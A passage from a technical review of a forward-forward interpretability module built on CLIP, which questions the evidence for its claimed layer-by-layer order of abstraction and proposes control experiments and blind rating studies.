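Shallower layers may also improve sooner than deeper ones, as suggested by experiments in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) that varied the length of training and the number and size of layers. If training stops for all layers at once, the third layer's features could be broader partly because training has refined them less. Training each layer to completion before starting the next would avoid this. Chen and colleagues compared the two schedules on CIFAR-10 and found almost the same accuracy (80.75 per cent layer by layer and 80.60 per cent jointly), although similar accuracy doesn't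 guarantee similar features.

### What a later layer can change

The module's layers can't add any information about the image that CLIP's finished embedding lacks. *Mono-Forward* (2025) states as a general rule that a layer's activity can't contain more information about the label than the input does. If CLIP's embedding doesn't record whether there is water behind the duck, the third layer can't recover that information.

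A later layer can isolate combinations that a single earlier neuron can't. Suppose that along one direction of the embedding, chains have a value of 3, padlocks −3 and loaves of bread 0. A first-layer neuron that reads this direction can respond to chains or to padlocks, but not to both, because it replaces negative values with zero. Two such neurons, one for each end, give (3, 0) for a chain, (0, 3) for a padlock and (0, 0) for a loaf. A second-layer neuron that adds the two numbers responds with 3 to chains and padlocks and with 0 to bread, so it groups two things that lie far apart in this direction.

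The best argument for depth is that if objects with a shared function look different, and therefore have distant embeddings, a second layer might be needed to bring them together. However, the same mechanism can just as easily combine chains with elephants, so it doesn't explain why the combinations make sense.

Later layers can also make features narrower. Suppose one first-layer neuron gives 6 for both eggnog and espresso, and another gives 6 for espresso only. A second-layer neuron can subtract the second activation from the first, which leaves 6 for eggnog and 0 for espresso. Depth allows both broadening and narrowing, so something else has to determine the direction. For example, Yao and colleagues obtained increasingly fine distinctions in forward-forward training by giving later layers narrower classes.

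Depth may not be necessary for the water neuron. CLIP embeds text and images in the same space, so a researcher could use the embedding of the phrase "water in the background" as the weights of a first-layer neuron. The neuron's activation would measure how well each image matches the phrase. If the images that activated it most showed water behind varied subjects, one layer would be enough to detect the concept, and the open question would be why training puts it in the third layer.

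Later layers can also lose information. The embedding from CLIP ViT-L/14 has 768 numbers, but if a category had ten first-layer neurons, its second layer would receive only ten. Those neurons were trained to distinguish their category from the others, so they would tend to keep information that helps identify it. For boats, that could include the water, while many details of individual boats would be lost.

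### The missing normalisation step

Hinton's forward-forward method rescales, or normalises, each layer's activations before passing them to the next layer. According to *Temporal-Difference Learning Using Distributed Error Signals* (2024), without this step the next layer often learns to copy its input and so reuses the goodness that the previous layer produced.

The equation for GCFF's layers contains no normalisation. Chen and colleagues standardise the input to each layer. Tang and colleagues don't mention this step in their paper, but they may have kept it in their code.

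If they left it out, that could itself produce broader features. Suppose the group for drinks has three first-layer neurons, one each for eggnog, espresso and red wine. A photograph of eggnog produces activations of (6, 0, 0), and a photograph of a lorry produces (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). A second-layer neuron that adds the three activations gives 6 for the eggnog and 0.3 for the lorry. It also gives 6 for a typical espresso or glass of red wine, so it looks like a general feature for drinks, even though it only sums first-layer activations.

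Now suppose the program rescales each list to a length of 1. The eggnog list becomes (1, 0, 0), which sums to 1, and the lorry list becomes (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), which sums to 1.73. The same neuron now responds more strongly to the lorry than to any drink, so the second layer has to meet its objective in another way.

Leaving out normalisation could therefore either prevent the order or help produce it. If the second layer copied the first, both would have the same features and there would be no order. If it added up the first layer's activations, narrow features would be followed by broad ones.

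Accuracy scores are unlikely to show which of these happened. *Mono-Forward* reports removing normalisation from a network trained on a similar contrast but with a global error signal. The change did not close the accuracy gap with ordinary backpropagation, so normalisation does not seem to cause that gap. The experiment did not measure what individual neurons responded to.

### Later layers under local training

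Tang and colleagues expected local learning to build a hierarchy because they believe it does so in the brain. In artificial networks trained this way, the evidence that later layers build on earlier ones is mixed.

Lorberbom, Gat and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Collaboration in the Forward-Forward Algorithm*, trained three-layer networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. A forward-forward network classifies an image by adding up the goodness of its layers for each possible label, so the researchers could also classify images using each layer alone. On all three datasets, each layer made more errors than the one before it. Adding the later layers' goodness to the first layer's also increased the number of errors. Lorberbom and colleagues conclude that the original algorithm has a limited ability to build hierarchical representations, because earlier layers train without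 any information about later ones.

They changed the algorithm so that each layer's loss also depends on the other layers' goodness. Each layer then did worse voting alone, but the layers did better together than under the original algorithm. So a later layer can contribute something useful when training allows for it, but depth alone did not ensure this.

*A Study of Forward-Forward Algorithm for Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) also found that earlier layers can be better suited to classification than later ones, depending on the task. The researchers saw a similar effect in networks trained by backpropagation on a goodness loss, so learning layer by layer can't be the whole cause. Tosato and colleagues likewise found that selective neurons appeared under the forward-forward objective whether or not the layers were trained separately.

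Chen and colleagues report a more favourable result. In their convolutional networks, accuracy on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 rose as they added layers, much as it did with backpropagation. But for CIFAR-10, they scored the deeper models on the combined outputs of all their layers, so the rise shows that the third layer adds something to the first two, not that it represents the image better than they do. For STL-10, combining the third and fourth layers improved the result by about 1 per cent over the fourth layer alone.

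They also examined which regions of an image mattered in each layer, and found that the higher layers focused on general contours and key objects. This is close to the usual progression in vision models and quite unlike a final layer that responds to the background. However, their networks took pixels as input, so far less processing came before the third or fourth layer than before the first layer of a module on top of CLIP.

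*Putting An End to End-to-End* (2019) gives further evidence that a network can learn well without one error signal running through it. Its method, Greedy InfoMax, divides a network into modules and trains each one with its own contrastive loss, which needs no labels, using backpropagation only inside the module. The network performs relatively well, which shows that separately trained modules can build usefully on one another. This doesn't establish an order of abstraction. A module can also contain several layers, whereas GCFF trains every layer separately.

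The most direct experiment on locality comes from Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*. They took a convolutional network with 12 layers and divided it into blocks. Error signals could pass between layers in the same block but not from one block to another, so they could vary how local the training was while the number of layers stayed at 12. They measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the diversity of the error signals that the layers received. For diversity, they used the effective rank,

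$$\mathrm{erank} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where each λ is the strength of the signals in one independent direction. Four directions with strengths of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 16/4 = 4. Strengths of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give 144/84, or about 1.7, because one direction dominates.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 12 blocks of 1 layer | 53.0 | 2.2 |
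| 4 blocks of 3 layers | 67.6 | 4.9 |
| 2 blocks of 6 layers | 76.2 | 7.6 |
| 1 block of 12 layers | 78.7 | 8.0 |
| Ordinary backpropagation | 85.7 | 31.7 |

The differences between neighbouring rows are partly noise, since each figure averages only three runs, but the overall trend is large. Networks of the same depth, trained on the same images, learned very different things depending on how far error signals could travel, so depth alone probably doesn't explain the result of any one of these arrangements.

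Wu and colleagues also explain the problem theoretically. They prove that, under certain conditions, the activity that different images produce in a layer becomes more alike with depth, with the similarity between every pair of images approaching its maximum. A very deep layer would then hardly distinguish one image from another. The proof assumes random, independent weights and a network with normalisation and residual connections, and it describes a trend over many layers. It therefore doesn't apply directly to a three-layer GCFF module.

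Broad features might also result from lost information. If the third layer had lost much of the information that separates ducks from boats, its neurons would respond to both, and their top images would show varied subjects. An observer could mistake this loss for abstraction. The images would share water only if some information about the water survived, so a selective loss of information about the subject would be enough to explain them, but a general loss would not.

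A simple classifier could test whether the third layer's response to water is independent of the foreground because the layer has lost information about the subject. If the classifier could still identify the subject, such as a duck, from the third layer's activity, the layer would represent water while retaining that information. If it could identify the subject from the first layer but not from the third, the independence would come at least partly from lost information.

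### Methods that build the levels in

Tang and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no earlier interpretation method recovers such an ordered hierarchy without prescribing its levels in advance. Other methods do prescribe the levels, so the cause of their order is clear.

A Matryoshka SAE, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues described in 2025, takes its name from the Russian nesting dolls. An ordinary SAE has to rebuild a layer's activity with all its features available. A Matryoshka SAE also has to rebuild it with only the first few features, then with a larger set that includes them, and so on. Leaving out details that vary between versions, its loss adds up the errors for all the chosen sizes *m*:

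$$L = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert^2.$$

Here *x* is the activity and *x̂*<sub>1:*m*</sub> is its reconstruction from the first *m* features. If the smallest set has only two features, using one for eggnog would waste it, because it would be inactive for nearly every image. Features such as "animal" and "artefact" would reduce the error more. Training therefore puts broad features before narrower ones. A researcher can test this explanation by changing the sizes of the sets.

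Other hierarchical SAEs attach to each broad feature a small set of narrower ones that can be active only when the broad feature is. Insight, a recent method for vision-language models, uses a hierarchical SAE to extract concepts at different levels of detail.

GCFF differs less from a Matryoshka SAE than it sounds. Tang and colleagues also chose the number of levels in advance, by giving the module three layers, and they chose the coarse categories. They did not prescribe which layer should have the broader features, so a consistent order is more surprising in GCFF than in a Matryoshka SAE, but they have to find the reason for it by experiment.

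In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025), Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues used people's choices of the odd one out among three images to adjust how one model measured the similarity between images. They then used this model to generate human-like choices for a much larger set of photographs, and trained other vision models to match those choices. The retrained models agreed better with people about both broad distinctions, such as between animals and vehicles, and finer ones within a category.

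This supervision teaches abstraction fairly directly, and it puts all the levels in one representation rather than giving each its own layer. Broad groups are far apart in that representation, and the members of each group are closer together. A model can therefore learn several levels of abstraction without separating them by depth.

### Experiments that would isolate depth

Tang and colleagues report no control experiments for the order of the layers. Several such experiments would take little compute, since the module is small and CLIP's own weights never change. Each should use the same rules for selecting neurons and the same numerical score for how much the main subjects of a neuron's top images vary.

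| Change | If the order remains | If the order disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the module's weights at their random starting values | CLIP, the architecture or the selection of neurons produces it without training | Training is necessary |
| Shuffle classes among categories of the same sizes | It doesn't depend on meaningful categories | The categories supplied part of it |
| Train all three layers together, with error signals passing back | Local learning is not necessary | Local learning contributes |
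| Give each layer the same number of neurons | Differences in width did not cause it | Width was part of the cause |
| Add normalisation between layers, or remove it | It doesn't depend on reusing earlier goodness | Reused goodness is a likely cause |
| Replace CLIP's embeddings with DINOv2's | Captions are not necessary | Captions may be necessary, though the models also differ in other ways |

Shuffling the categories might leave fewer interpretable neurons in every layer, because training on a category that contains eggnog, lorries and terriers favours neurons that respond to unrelated things. The researcher would therefore have to compare the layers within each module, as well as the shuffled module with the original.

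Every version also needs several runs with different random starting weights. If every order of the three layers' scores were equally likely, a single run would give the reported order by chance one time in six, and five independent runs would all give it one time in 7,776. The results for ImageNet and STL-10 count as two runs at most.

The most direct test of depth would be to train the third layer straight on CLIP's embedding, keeping its training settings and number of neurons the same. If neurons for watery backgrounds appeared as often as they do in the full module, they would not need two layers beneath them. If they appeared only when the lower layers were present, across repeated runs and within the same categories, that would be good evidence that depth is part of the cause.

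## What top-activating images can support

Experiments on what causes the order of features across layers rest on the assumption that the order exists. Tang and colleagues' evidence for it is "qualitative inspection" of the images that most activate the neurons in each layer. Twenty photographs can suggest what one neuron responds to, but a claim about a layer covers hundreds of neurons, and readers see only the ones the researchers chose to show.

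### From activations to a figure

Tang and colleagues describe keeping only the 20 neurons per layer whose top images are most similar to one another in CLIP's embedding. If they followed that rule on ImageNet, the AI judges evaluated at most 7 per cent of the neurons in each layer.

For the neurons that remain, readers see only the images with the highest activations. These images can't show how broad a feature is, since a neuron for eggnog and a neuron for all drinks can have the same top 20.

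Someone then has to describe what the photographs share, and most sets have several true descriptions. A set of ducks, swans and rowing boats on lakes could be described by its objects ("boats and water birds"), by what they all do ("things that float") or by its background ("lakes"). A researcher who knows that the neuron is in the third layer, and expects to find backgrounds there, will probably choose "lakes".

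The last step is to arrange the examples by layer. The caption of Tang and colleagues' main figure labels the layers specific, functional and abstract, so a reader looks at the photographs with those words in mind.

### Finding new hypotheses

Unlike methods that match neurons to a list of labels, top-activating images can reveal a concept that isn't on the list. Network Dissection had no labels for uses, so it could not have returned "things that fasten", and CLIP-Dissect can only return a single word.

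Stevens and colleagues found an SAE feature in CLIP that responds to car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. ImageNet has no class for accidents, so a search by class label would have missed it. The closest feature they found in DINOv2 did not respond reliably to all of these pictures. Comparing the two features' responses to the images led them to the useful hypothesis that captions help a model group things that look different.

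A few examples can also be enough to support a claim that something exists. If one neuron in the module passed a proper test for responding to fasteners, that would show that the module can contain a functional feature. But a few examples provide very little evidence of how common a feature is, and the claimed order of the layers depends on that. It requires object features to be more common in the first layer than in the others, functional features in the second, and background features in the third.

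### How selection can produce an order

Suppose that depth has no effect, and that every layer contains specific, functional and background features in equal shares. A researcher examines 20 neurons per layer and looks for one specific feature in the first, one functional feature in the second and one background feature in the third. If *p* is the share of the wanted kind in each layer and *n* is the number of neurons examined, the probability of finding all three examples is

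$$P = \big(1 - (1-p)^n\big)^3.$$

With *p* = 1/3 and *n* = 20, the chance of finding no suitable neuron in a layer is (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.0003. The probability of completing the figure is therefore about 0.999, even though the layers don't differ. The researcher could complete a figure with the opposite order just as easily.

This becomes difficult only when the wanted kind is very rare. The table also includes a larger pool because Tang and colleagues report scores for 430 neurons, about 72 for each layer on each dataset.

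| Share of the wanted kind in each layer | 1 neuron per layer | 20 neurons per layer | 72 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.04 | 0.999 | Almost 1 |
| 10 per cent | 0.001 | 0.68 | 0.998 |
| 5 per cent | 0.0001 | 0.26 | 0.93 |

The formula treats the neurons as independent draws. Neurons from the same category probably resemble one another, which would make the effective numbers smaller.

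The extra examples in Tang and colleagues' appendix are only modest evidence unless readers know how many neurons the team looked at and left out. With equal shares and 20 neurons per layer, a researcher would have an 85 per cent chance of finding at least five suitable neurons in a given layer, and about a 61 per cent chance of finding at least five in every layer.

The figure from Tang and colleagues would therefore look much the same whether or not the layers differ, though this doesn't mean that they searched for neurons to fit a story. Counting the neurons of each kind in each layer would settle whether the layers differ. If the three kinds were equally common, there would be about a 1 in 6,000 chance that at least 15 of 20 randomly chosen neurons in one layer were of the expected kind. Tang and colleagues could classify the neurons they have already scored and report the counts for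 each layer, though their method of choosing neurons would complicate the result.

### Choosing neurons by similarity

Ranking neurons by the similarity of their top images favours coherent sets by design. This is a sensible way to find neurons worth looking at, but the scores then describe the clearest neurons rather than typical ones. For example, if 20 neurons in a layer of 300 have an alignment score of 0.85 and the other 280 have a score of 0.5, the average is 0.85 for the 20 selected neurons but 0.52 for the whole layer.

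The ranking also depends on CLIP. Images far out in the same direction of its embedding space are often close to one another, so part of the coherence may come from how CLIP arranges images. Ranking the neurons with DINOv2's embeddings would be a fairer check.

The ranking supports Tang and colleagues' case in one respect. Twenty pictures of eggnog should be more similar in CLIP's embedding than twenty pictures of different subjects in front of water, so the ranking should favour neurons for specific objects in every layer. If most of the 20 neurons selected in the third layer were still for backgrounds, neurons for specific objects would have to be rare there. That would be evidence for the order, but showing it again requires counts of the selected neurons.

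### What two AI judges can agree on

The two AI judges agreed on 91.0 per cent of the captions, and their kappa of 0.687 implies that about 71 per cent agreement would occur by chance. These figures and the judges' average scores imply that, of the 8,600 captions, both judges approved about 6,720, both rejected about 1,105, and they disagreed on the other 775. GPT-5.4-mini rejected about 1,470 captions, and Gemini-3-Flash approved a quarter of those. The judges are thus much less consistent about when a concept is absent than about when it is present, and a judge would expose a bad label by deciding that the concept is absent.

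The labels could be wrong even if the judges agreed perfectly. Both judges read captions by GPT-5.4-mini, which also wrote the explanations, so an error in a caption affects both. The judges also see captions only for images that activate the neuron, so an explanation loses points for being too narrow but not for being too broad. The invented counts below show this effect for an eggnog neuron.

| Explanation | Fits the top 20 images | Fits 20 random images | Alignment score | Score minus random rate |
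|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggnog in a glass mug with nutmeg | 12 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Eggnog | 19 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Something to eat or drink | 20 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| An object in the foreground | 20 | 18 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The alignment score is highest for the two vaguest explanations. Subtracting the rate at which each explanation fits random images puts "eggnog" first and "an object in the foreground" last. The subtraction also matters for the threshold of 0.5, because an explanation that fits 60 per cent of all photographs will score about 0.6 for a neuron that responds at random.

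Labelling neurons from their top-activating images can make unselective neurons look abstract. If a neuron's top images have little in common, a language model that has to describe them in one sentence will tend to write something general, such as "outdoor scenes with natural surroundings". The judges will find that this description fits most of the captions, so the neuron will have an abstract label and a high score. If neurons became less selective from layer to layer, their labels would become more general, and the module would seem to develop more abstract concepts.

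### Patterns in random directions

Language researchers have compared top examples with random baselines, and their results give reason for caution. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers. Annotators looked at the ten sentences that most activated a neuron and noted whether they shared a pattern. They did the same for random directions, which mix all the neurons, and for random sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set came from top activations or a random draw.

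| What the annotators saw | Number of sets | Both found a pattern | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns were real, since random sentences rarely had one. But random directions had them as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern was not evidence that a neuron was dedicated to a concept.

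The patterns also changed with the source of the sentences. For one neuron, the top sentences from a question-and-answer site were questions about what songs mean, those from Wikipedia were about dated historical events, and those from novels described people taking out documents or a walkie-talkie. Across four collections of text, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. They suggest that sentences with similar meanings lie close together in the model, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction belong to the same cluster, and that each collection of text has its own clusters.

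CLIP could easily cause the same illusion, because its training also brings similar images together. Results for convolutional networks are more encouraging. In the Network Dissection experiment, random mixtures of neurons matched far fewer concepts than the original neurons did. Nobody has reported this comparison for a GCFF module, though it would be easy to make. Tang and colleagues trained a separate module on each of their two datasets, so they didn't test whether a neuron keeps its meaning when the photographs change. Running the ImageNet module on photographs from another source would show whether the fastener neuron still responds most strongly to fasteners.

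### Models with random weights

A stricter baseline removes what the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They drew 100 features at random from each SAE. A language model wrote an explanation for each feature, then used the explanation to tell words that activated the feature from words that didn't. An explanation can't pass this test by being vague enough to fit every word.

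The scores were still similar for trained and random models in many settings, especially for larger models. A random network gives a word similar numbers each time it appears, so an SAE can find features for single words, which are easy to explain. When the researchers gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, scores fell almost to chance.

Heap and colleagues also tried a rough measure of abstraction, entropy, which they calculated much as Järve and colleagues did, but over words instead of image labels. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but not in random ones. The interpretability score did not show this difference, which is a good reason to measure abstraction directly in the GCFF module too.

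In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the model. They fixed either the directions that an SAE uses to rebuild activity or the weights that determine when its features are active. In a milder version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

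The milder version is only partly random, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 can turn by about 37 degrees from its starting point, which leaves considerable room to learn in a space with thousands of dimensions. But the failure is clearer on artificial data that Korznikov and colleagues built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although all four accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the data.

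### Photographs from a network trained on noise

The closest result for vision comes from Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*. They gave a 12-layer version of CLIP 1.3 million images of pure noise and trained an SAE for each layer only on the resulting activity. They then ran the 50,000 ImageNet validation images through the model and, for each feature in a random sample, collected the 16 images that activated it most.

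Many of the image sets were coherent. Suresh and colleagues counted a feature as interpretable if the labels of its 16 images had an average similarity above 0.75 in CLIP's text embedding. They also added some features' directions to CLIP's activity for unrelated images. Some features passed this test, which required CLIP to then give the feature's own label to all 32 images in a batch.

The steering test suggests that these features' directions matter to CLIP. But the concepts must come from CLIP, since the noise contained none. So an auxiliary network can have convincing top images without having learned any concept from photographs. The same could be true of some neurons in a GCFF module, in which case we would learn about CLIP from their top images, but little about forward-forward training.

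The examples in the paper's appendix run in almost the opposite order to Tang and colleagues'. One feature at layer 3 responds to watery backgrounds with birds in front, and one at layer 5 responds to scenes with clouds and water. At layer 12, the three example features respond to jack-o'-lanterns, elephants and cat faces. These examples are just as weak as evidence that CLIP goes from backgrounds to specific objects, because the appendix shows only three features per layer, and layers 9 and 10 include features for snowy scenes and mountain landscapes.

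### How well people read the images

People learn something from top-activating images. In 2021, Judy Borowski and colleagues showed participants images that activated a neuron strongly and others that activated it least, then asked them which of two new images would also activate it strongly. Borowski and colleagues concluded that natural images explain a neuron's activity better than synthetic pictures made to activate it.

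Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this task. They replaced the most activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which should reveal almost nothing about the neuron. Guessing would give 50 per cent, but participants were right 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, because they could still rule out the image that resembled the least activating examples. Earlier work with the original task reported accuracies of 83 and 80 per cent, so elimination accounts for some of that success, but not most of it.

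Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two harder tasks and tested SAE features from the last layer of six vision transformers. Each participant saw nine highly activating images, heatmaps showing where the feature was active, and a synthetic picture. In one task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image. In the other, they described the feature in writing and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

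| Model | Locating the feature (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on class labels (ViT-B) | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People located features well above chance in every model. But they were most confident about DINOv2, which came last of the six models on both other measures in the table. So a reader's feeling that a set of photographs has an obvious meaning is poor evidence that the reader has named it correctly.

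People found features easier to interpret in models whose features were active in small regions. Diffuse features, which mix an object with its wider surroundings, gave them no clear clue. The correlation is strong but is based on only six models. If it also holds among features within a single model, people may be worst at naming the kind of feature that Tang and colleagues report in their third layer. Readers of their figures also have less information, because a GCFF neuron has no heatmap.

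### Testing a label by intervention

Researchers can also test a label by changing the feature and observing the result. Stevens and colleagues argue that attractive pictures of what a neuron prefers can't show whether the feature drives a model's behaviour, and cite a 2023 paper by Robert Geirhos and colleagues on how unreliable such synthetic pictures can be. Their own method converts a layer's activity into SAE features, changes one feature, converts the result back into layer activity and adds whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. The rest of the model then runs as usual.

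When Stevens and colleagues suppressed a feature for blue feathers in a photograph of a blue jay, CLIP's prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. When they suppressed a sand feature in DINOv2, a classifier relabelled the beach as "earth, ground" and "water", while the rest of the picture kept its labels. These results support the features' names much better than a set of top images could. But they are selected examples, and the paper does not report how often these interventions fail.

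Interventions need a baseline as well. Korznikov and colleagues found that the SAEs with random parts scored 0.73 on a standard test of editing facts in language models, while fully trained ones scored 0.72. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that training found the right feature.

The same procedure won't work directly on a GCFF module, because the module has no step that converts its neurons back into CLIP's activity. A researcher could still switch off neurons inside the module. Suppose the fastener neuron combines one first-layer neuron for chains with another for padlocks. Switching off the chain neuron should then remove chains from the fastener neuron's top images and leave the padlocks. This would test whether the second layer builds functional features from object features, as a hierarchy would require. Looking at each layer's top images separately can't show this.

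### A blind rating study

A better study of the order would choose its neurons at random. For example, researchers could draw 100 of the ImageNet module's coarse categories and take one random neuron per layer from each, for a total of 300 neurons. Every layer would then have the same mix of categories. With 100 neurons per layer, a share of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

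The raters should not know which layer a neuron comes from. Bolukbasi's team similarly hid the source of its sentences, and the 2025 study of vision transformers did not tell raters whether they were judging neurons or SAE features. The raters would also see random sets of photographs and neurons from a module with random weights, mixed in with the others. The random sets would show how often raters find patterns that aren't there.

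Each display should cover the whole range of activation. It could have five images near the neuron's maximum activation, five each at about three quarters, half and a quarter of that maximum, and five that barely activate the neuron. These last five should come from the same ImageNet classes as the top images. For example, if images of ducks on ponds activate a neuron, the raters also need to see images of ducks on grass that barely activate it.

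The researchers would write the rubric before anyone sees the images:

| Rating | What the active images share | What the inactive images should show |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | One kind of object in at least four fifths of them | Similar scenes or similar-looking things without the object |
| Functional | Several kinds of object that have the same use but differ in shape and material | Similar-looking objects with other uses |
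| Background | The same surroundings behind several kinds of subject | The same kinds of subject in other surroundings |
| Other | A colour, texture or shape, or nothing the rater can name | No requirement |

Two people could rate each display independently. Adding neurons would probably help more than adding raters per neuron, since Colin and colleagues found in a pilot that the number of features mattered more for a stable result than the number of repeated trials. If the inactive images don't include the right contrast, the rater should say so, and the researchers could add suitable photographs.

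To test for a trend, the researchers could score specific features as 1, functional as 2 and background as 3, leaving out "other", and compare the first and third layers within each category. Suppose the two scores differ in 60 of the 100 categories. If depth had no effect, the third layer should score higher in about 30 of them, and it would score higher in 40 or more less than 1 per cent of the time. If training causes the trend, it should also be clearly weaker in the module with random weights.

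A trend alone would not confirm all three stages. The table gives invented ratings for two modules, as percentages of the neurons in each layer.

| | Specific | Functional | Background | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module A, layer 1 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Module A, layer 2 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Module A, layer 3 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 2.7 |
| Module B, layer 1 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Module B, layer 2 | 45 | 10 | 45 | 2.0 |
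| Module B, layer 3 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 2.7 |

Both modules have the same average scores and would pass the same trend test, but only module A has a functional stage. In module B, the second layer is just a mixture of objects and backgrounds. The researchers would therefore have to test separately whether functional features are more common in the second layer than in the other two.
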